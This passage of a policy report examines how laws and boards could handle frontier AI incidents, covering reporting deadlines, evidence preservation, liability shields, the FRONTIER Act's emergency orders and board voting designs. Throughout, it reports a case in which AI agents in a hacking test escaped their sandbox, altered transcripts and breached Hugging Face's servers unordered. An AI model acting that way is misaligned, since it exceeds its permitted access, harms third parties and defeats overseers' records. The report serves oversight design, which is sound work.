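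| CIRCIA (2022) | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | Critical infrastructure organisations to CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for a ransom | Final rule still under White House review on 11 November 2026 |

California's deadlines come from Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies New York's 72-hour deadline as one of the main differences from California's law.

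The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. If OpenAI had been required to report the scanning it found on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have produced a report by 30 June, eleven days before its agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. If the duty had begun only when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, around 20 July, the deadlines would have fallen around 23 July and 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made a difference. New York's 72-hour deadline would help most with early warnings, but its definition of a reportable incident largely excludes them.

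A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not make a company discover incidents sooner, as Anthropic's false police tip showed. The TechRadar article reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. These delays may have different causes, so a report should state when the incident happened, when the company found it and when it first told anyone. Comparing these dates lets a board distinguish poor monitoring from a deadline that is too long or a penalty that is too small.

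Reports filed quickly contain mistakes. CIRCIA deals with this by requiring supplementary reports as new information emerges, which allows the first one to be short. An AI board mainly needs to learn from the first report which systems the agents can still reach and whether the agents are still running.

CIRCIA also shows that leaving definitions for later can delay reporting rules. Congress passed the law in March 2022 and told CISA to write the rules. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that the agency proposed them in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then missed a target of May 2026. More than 1,200 people took part in meetings about them that June. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent a final version to the White House on 1 October, after commenters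 asked for clearer definitions and less overlap with other reporting duties. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into the overlap, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

An AI law should be easier to finish because there are far fewer frontier developers than the roughly 316,000 organisations CISA estimated its proposed rules would cover. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, sees the same weakness in OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, which uses the term "critical safety incident" without a settled meaning. Lawmakers could avoid the wait by putting a rough definition in the statute that applies until the agency replaces it.

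### What evidence to keep

A New York incident report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These details are enough to alert a board but not to explain what happened.

A company may routinely delete the records that explain an incident. The October guidance calls for companies to keep model weights, intermediate versions, network logs and the actions that safeguards rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. Investigators can often repeat a failure in ordinary software, but AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, according to participants in a NIST workshop described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A lost record may therefore be impossible to recreate.

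The guidance also advises having people verify key facts and using models from a different family to check the analysis. Both steps are sensible after an incident in which agents altered transcripts. Logs from the system an agent entered are even better, because the agent's developer doesn't control them, although an intruder with administrator access might.

GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. The duty should begin when staff first notice something odd, since a company with 15 days to report could otherwise lose a lot of evidence before the board knew to ask for it. Keeping everything is expensive and can conflict with privacy rules if the logs contain personal data. A board could limit these problems by requiring developers to keep all data from affected runs and the rest for a shorter period.

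### Candour and liability

A useful report describes what failed, which warnings staff missed and when they knew. Plaintiffs and prosecutors would want the same information. National Law Review notes that the October guidance does not address legal privilege, and advises companies to run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, to keep what protection they can. That advice is reasonable, but it is in tension with the practice of sharing timelines and transcripts with victims.

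Aviation has a partial answer. After the TWA crash the FAA set up a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

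*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as the recipient of reports as important. Judged by NASA's example, the Super Intelligence Force is a poor choice to receive companies' reports of their own mistakes. The FTC's chairman helps lead it and the Justice Department works with it, so a company would have to assume that anything it reported could reach an enforcement lawyer. CAISI would be a better recipient for near misses because it has technical staff and can't penalise anyone, but the law would need to bar it from passing on names.

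NASA's system would be difficult to apply directly to AI. It receives around 100,000 reports a year from a large population of pilots and other aviation workers, which makes anonymity realistic. With only a handful of frontier developers, a description of an unusual escape could identify the company even without its name. Shielding a developer from a lawsuit could also leave a victim to pay for the damage, whereas sparing a pilot a suspension does the public little harm.

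A better compromise is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. CIRCIA, the US cyber incident reporting law, already does this. Courts can't admit a report as evidence, and agencies generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained only from it, but plaintiffs can still demand the underlying logs and question the engineers. The company can still be held liable for the incident, but reporting it honestly doesn't put the company in a worse position.

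GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much more developers would disclose with this protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests protection from liability. For a voluntary scheme, it proposes a kind of bond that developers pay on joining and recover gradually if they take part in good faith. Both ideas need a way to withdraw the benefit when a company hides something. Serious incidents should stay outside the confidential channel, as accidents do in aviation, because victims need to know who harmed them and a regulator may have to act.

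### Reports nobody analyses

Agencies can collect reports without acting on them. LawAI finds it unclear what will happen after companies send reports to California's emergency office, and the public may never see them. The office must limit access to reports on internal use to people with a specific need to know. This protects trade secrets, but it also means few people can notice when two companies have had the same failure.

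The remedy starts with a common format. CISA's new form, released on 9 November, uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods so that the agency's analysts can connect incidents that look unrelated. AI incidents have no equivalent yet. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to examine what technical evidence and context AI incident reports should include. A board would also need analysts with time to read the reports, and a duty to tell whoever filed each one what it did with the information. If a board has received dozens of reports but issued no warnings and asked no follow-up questions, probably no one is analysing them.

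California's first annual summary of incident reports is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that incidents went unreported or that none met SB 53's high reporting threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

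## Designing the board's powers, votes and safeguards

Anyone drafting a law for the next AI incident has to decide whether a board should give orders. A board can combine what several agencies know and restrain an overzealous official, but it takes longer to decide. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay would do.

Suppose a single official makes the wrong decision in 20% of cases, a board does so in 10%, and a wrong decision costs $50 million on average. Before counting the cost of delay, the board saves (0.20 − 0.10) × $50 million = $5 million per case. If AI agents are attacking another company and each hour of delay costs $1 million, the board is the better choice only if it takes less than five hours longer than the official. If a company wants to restart a paused test and each hour of delay costs $20,000, the board can take ten days longer and still be the better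 choice. These figures are invented, but one procedure is unlikely to suit both decisions when the cost of delay differs this much.

### Regulator, lead agency or board

A single regulator can act within hours, and everyone knows whom to blame if it doesn't. But a company that wants lenient treatment has to win over only one office, and one official can go too far. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June order against Anthropic shows both the speed and the risk.

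A lead agency with an advisory board is nearly as fast and hears from more experts. The European Commission works this way when it consults the AI Board and then decides for itself. The agency can ignore the advice, though a duty to publish its reasons would make that more awkward.

A board that decides by majority vote is harder to capture and limits what one hostile official can do. But it is slower, may deadlock, and blurs responsibility for a failure. It offers less protection against overreach if every member serves the same president, since they may all want to please him.

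A law can combine these arrangements. One agency or a few duty officers could order a short stop, and a board could then decide whether to extend it, what the company must fix and when it may restart.

### An industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, a Frontier AI Standards Body, on 14 July 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes it as modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is itself supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published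 his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

Industry funding could pay for experts whom the government struggles to hire, but it risks industry capture of the board. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities, and Nguyen and colleagues see the same problem in AI companies funding their own evaluators. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry, but the public governors' interests can change over time.

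Nguyen and colleagues propose that money from outside the industry pay for writing the safety standards, while AI companies fund shared testing tools and public-interest institutions run the evaluations. Companies would have to commit funding and access to their models together, for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would make the body more independent, but the plan would lose some of its appeal because someone else would have to pay for the standards.

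They also argue that choosing the institutional form was never the hard part. That may be true of testing, but it matters who issues an emergency order. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An industry body that ordered an AI company to stop might face the same objection, so it would be safer for the body to recommend a stop and for a government agency to order it.

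### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for emergency orders would give one cabinet member the power to issue them. It appears in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft with no legal force that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for comment in June 2026. On 23 July they introduced one part of the draft as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

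Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

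| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary must find | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding, with facts and reasons |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| The company's chance to respond | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | A hearing beforehand, if the company applies within 10 days of the provisional order |
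| Court review | None before a final order, except for constitutional claims | A federal court in Washington; the order stays in force unless the court suspends it |

The deadlines can leave little time for a final order. If a company waits ten days to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

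Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

The high threshold might have kept the Secretary from stopping the Hugging Face attack. The agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, but the threshold also requires a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. He could have argued that such a risk existed because intruders inside Hugging Face might tamper with software that many companies download. That argument would have been much weaker on 27 June, when OpenAI had seen only suspicious scanning inside its own network.

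The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent several agencies from threatening a company at once, and it would stop any other agency from using its own powers on that ground if the Secretary refused to act. Officials could still overreach by citing a smaller danger, which the clause doesn't cover. Lutnick's export order to Anthropic might have survived if Commerce had cited concerns about ordinary hacking.

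LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but their plans for AI are still unclear. To protect their committees' jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI.

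### When a missed deadline releases the model

OpenAI published its own framework for a federal law in early June 2026. It would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

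Suppose companies submit twelve models in a year and CAISI can evaluate only eight on time. The other four may be released without a completed evaluation, and a government that wanted to weaken the system could cut CAISI's staff. Khan makes this objection and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extension would give testers more time without letting them delay a model indefinitely, but its length would need a cap, or an understaffed agency could unintentionally block releases across the industry.

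OpenAI's version prevents any single official from using the evaluation to censor or punish a company, and it lets developers plan their launches. Publishing a damning result might be enough to stop a company that cares about its reputation. But OpenAI's version offers much less protection against a danger that appears suddenly or can't be undone, because liability comes only after the harm.

Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system closer to aviation regulation, in which the government could block a release or reverse one that failed its tests. Both companies support mandatory testing, but they disagree on whether the government should have these powers, which is the question that matters most for decision power.

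### A safety board for a government project

The strongest proposed board would oversee the government itself. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the United States has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one state-run project. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise.

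Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to decide whether the project may train a larger model or use a trained one internally. The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before training a model, before the later stages that refine it, before using it internally and before giving it wider access to computers or data. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board, so the project would stay at its current stage if the board were closely divided.

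Hastings-Woodhouse draws on two historical bodies, neither of which had binding power. The Interim Committee, which the American government set up in 1945 within the Manhattan Project, advised the President on nuclear energy. It was civilian-led, which she wants to copy, but its four scientific advisers were not full members and could not bind it. Her preferred model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. By law, its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and it can have at most five, with no more than three from one party. The department must give the board access and answer its recommendations, but may reject them. She looks to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, as a model for binding power.

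Under Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency procedure, any engineer who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run paused at once, through a designated colleague. Keeping it paused would require a written justification within about an hour. If the threat looked credible, the case would reach the board within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this procedure, and suggests faster review of pause requests as an alternative.

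She also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far beyond today's, which makes long pauses likely. A president who believed a rival country was catching up would face great pressure to replace a board that kept refusing. The design is therefore only as strong as the members' protection from dismissal, which has weakened since she wrote.

### Scope and emergency orders

The law should cover testing and internal use, because the Hugging Face attack came from a test. The FRONTIER Act would cover both, whereas Europe's AI Act exempts research before release. The American bill would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover them. A drafter could let the agency lower the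 threshold too, or extend the law to models that fail a test of dangerous abilities.

An agency should need more evidence to order a longer stop. A control incident, as the October guidance defines it, could justify a 72-hour pause. A suspension of several months does far more damage to a company, so it should require something closer to the FRONTIER Act's finding.

The order should name the models, computers and activities that must stop. An order on 27 June covering the whole hacking test would have had a better chance of preventing the July attack than one that stopped a single run. The order should also say what the company must prove before restarting, so that it can start repairs immediately.

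### Votes, defaults and appeals

Requiring more votes to stop a test makes a board less likely to stop a harmless one, but also less likely to stop a dangerous one. Suppose three duty officers each judge correctly 90% of the time, independently.

| Votes needed for a stop | Dangerous runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
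| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes out of three to stop a run looks best in this example. If 10 in every 100 alerts are dangerous, requiring one vote would stop about 24 harmless runs, while requiring two would stop between two and three. Real officers reading the same alert would share more of their mistakes than the example assumes. Seating a technical expert from outside the lead agency would reduce these shared mistakes, provided the expert saw the raw logs rather than only the lead agency's summary.

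The default should change as a case proceeds. A short emergency stop could lapse unless the full board extended it by majority vote, so that a forgotten order would not stay in force against a company. Once the board has confirmed the danger, the company should need the board's approval to restart. A deadlock would then leave the company waiting, so the law needs to limit the wait, perhaps by sending a tied case to the head of the lead agency within a week.

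The law also has to say whether an order stays in force during an appeal. The FRONTIER Act would keep it in force, but most challenges could not reach a court for up to 45 days, which is a long time to rely on one official's preliminary judgement. It would be better to keep the order in force but have a judge review it within a few days. The company should see the unclassified evidence against it, as the court required in Ralls v. CFIUS.

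### Staff, removal and expiry

A board with emergency powers needs people available at all hours. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Three posts take about 13 people. An on-call rota would be cheaper, but officials answering their phones at night would be tired and know less about the case.

According to Khan, the Great American AI Act draft implied funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year. Khan expects skilled staff and classified computing to be harder to obtain than computing power in general. Many of the best evaluators will come from the companies they will judge. The law can require them to stay out of cases involving a former employer and to wait before returning to one.

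The FRONTIER Act does little to establish its own office, a problem raised in the critical essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a fixed term or a Senate vote, and the bill would fund the office only through registration fees.

Congress usually made boards independent through removal protections, which let the president dismiss a member only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court ended these protections for agency officials in June 2026, so drafters can no longer rely on them. Expert qualifications, staggered terms and limits on how many members can belong to one party still make it harder to fill a board with loyalists. Requiring the president to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal would at least cause some embarrassment, if the courts allowed it.

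A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, forces Congress to check whether emergency powers are still necessary. But Congress may let the powers expire without deciding that they are unnecessary. In July 2023 it failed to renew the programme that let CISA inspect high-risk chemical plants' defences against terrorists, and the inspections stopped. A compulsory review after three years would give critics a chance to change the law with less risk of it lapsing by accident.

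### Three designs and the Hugging Face clock

The Hugging Face attack allows a rough estimate of how these choices affect speed. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This example puts the escape at hour 0, the alert at hour 0.5 and the breach at hour 30.5. OpenAI's dates for the escape and the compromise of the production servers suggest a longer gap, so 30.5 hours is a cautious figure.

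The three designs are a coordinating board like the Super Intelligence Force, which must ask Commerce to act; the Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act; and a deciding board with three duty officers, two of whom can order a stop. The estimates rest on these assumptions:

- OpenAI's new monitoring was already running in July and worked as it did in the replay.
- Staff took one hour to confirm the alert. In a separate escape in September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it appeared, but confirming an escape takes longer than opening an alert.
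- OpenAI did not stop the agents itself.
- Under the coordinating board, OpenAI reported voluntarily after 24 hours, the members took another 24 to meet, and Commerce took 72 to issue an order, as long as it took over Anthropic's models in June.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI used the full 72 hours the bill allows for an incident report, and the Secretary needed six hours to issue a provisional order without notice.
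- Under the deciding board, the law required a report within one hour, and the duty officers took two hours to decide.
- The incident met each design's legal trigger, the order covered the right systems, and OpenAI obeyed at once.

| Hours spent on each step | Coordinating board | Secretary under the FRONTIER Act | Board with duty officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and confirmation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
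| Company's report | 24 | 72 | 1 |
| Calling a meeting | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision and order | 72 | 6 | 2 |
| Total hours to a binding stop | 121.5 | 79.5 | 4.5 |
| Compared with the breach | 91 hours late | 49 hours late | 26 hours early |

The outcome under the FRONTIER Act depends almost entirely on the reporting deadline. If OpenAI had reported as soon as it confirmed the alert, the Secretary could have stopped the agents at hour 7.5, 23 hours before the breach. The coordinating board would still have been 67 hours late. A deciding board would do much worse without duty officers. If its full membership needed 24 hours to meet, the order would arrive at hour 28.5, only two hours before the breach, and a slow confirmation would use up that margin.

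Some of the assumptions are generous. The incident might not have met the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and Commerce's export powers probably don't cover a company's internal test, so the first two designs might have produced no order. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, on an attack it had already studied. The replay doesn't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack, or how many false alarms the duty officers would face.

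Without the new monitoring, an alert in July would have come too late for any of the three designs to prevent the breach. The alert that led OpenAI to Hugging Face's stolen credentials came on 19 July, about eight days after the agents reached the production servers. Counting from the earlier warning on 27 June, even the coordinating board's 121.5 hours would have ended by about 2 July, six days before the agents reached the internet. But the board would have needed the power to act on scanning inside a company's own network, so a low threshold for a short pause could matter more than a fast vote.

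If OpenAI had stopped the agents when the alert came, no order would have been necessary. A law could require developers to pause a test after any confirmed escape until a senior person outside the testing team approves a restart. The board would then mainly have to deal with companies that broke this law.

### After a change of government

A new president or Congress can weaken a board without abolishing it. The table lists common ways to do so and provisions that would slow each one.

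| How the board loses power | Example | Provision that slows it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president revokes its founding order | President Biden's White House AI Council in 2025 | A statute | Congress can repeal it |
| The president dismisses its members | The Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025 | A named official who can issue emergency orders when the board has too few members | The president can replace that official too |
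| The money stops | Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 | Fees on developers that don't need a yearly vote | The board's own head may decline to spend them |
| New guidance narrows its powers | FSOC's 2019 rules on designating companies | A trigger written into the statute | Officials can read the trigger narrowly |
| Nobody uses the power | FSOC since 2014 | A duty to answer each report by a deadline, with reasons | The answer can always be no |

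Dismissals can disable a board even if its statute doesn't change. In January 2025 President Trump removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions. The removal left the board with fewer than the three members it needs for a quorum, and it could not decide cases for most of that year. An AI board without a quorum could not extend an emergency stop, so its statute should specify who decides until the quorum is restored.

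Independent funding also offers only limited protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can draw money from the Federal Reserve without asking Congress each year. In February 2025, its new acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter and ordered staff to stop working. A statute can set a minimum number of evaluators and require the agency's head to report vacancies to Congress, which at least makes neglect visible before an incident.

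Another protection is to give some enforcement power to officials the president doesn't control. Under the U.S. House text, state attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and could sue companies that broke the reporting and auditing rules. They could not issue or enforce emergency orders, so a Secretary who disliked such orders could still choose not to use them.

The same bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on those subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets. The sponsors want to avoid what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, calls a "patchwork of state regulations". Preemption would spare companies duplicate work, but if a later administration neglected the federal office, states could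 not fill the gap with new rules.

Khan raises a related worry that OpenAI's framework could displace state laws years before the federal testing methods are ready. One clause could address both problems by displacing state laws only once the federal office had published its rules, hired its evaluators and begun reviewing reports, and by restoring those laws if the office stopped doing this work. A president could still neglect the office, but companies that had lobbied for a single national rule would have a reason to want it properly staffed.
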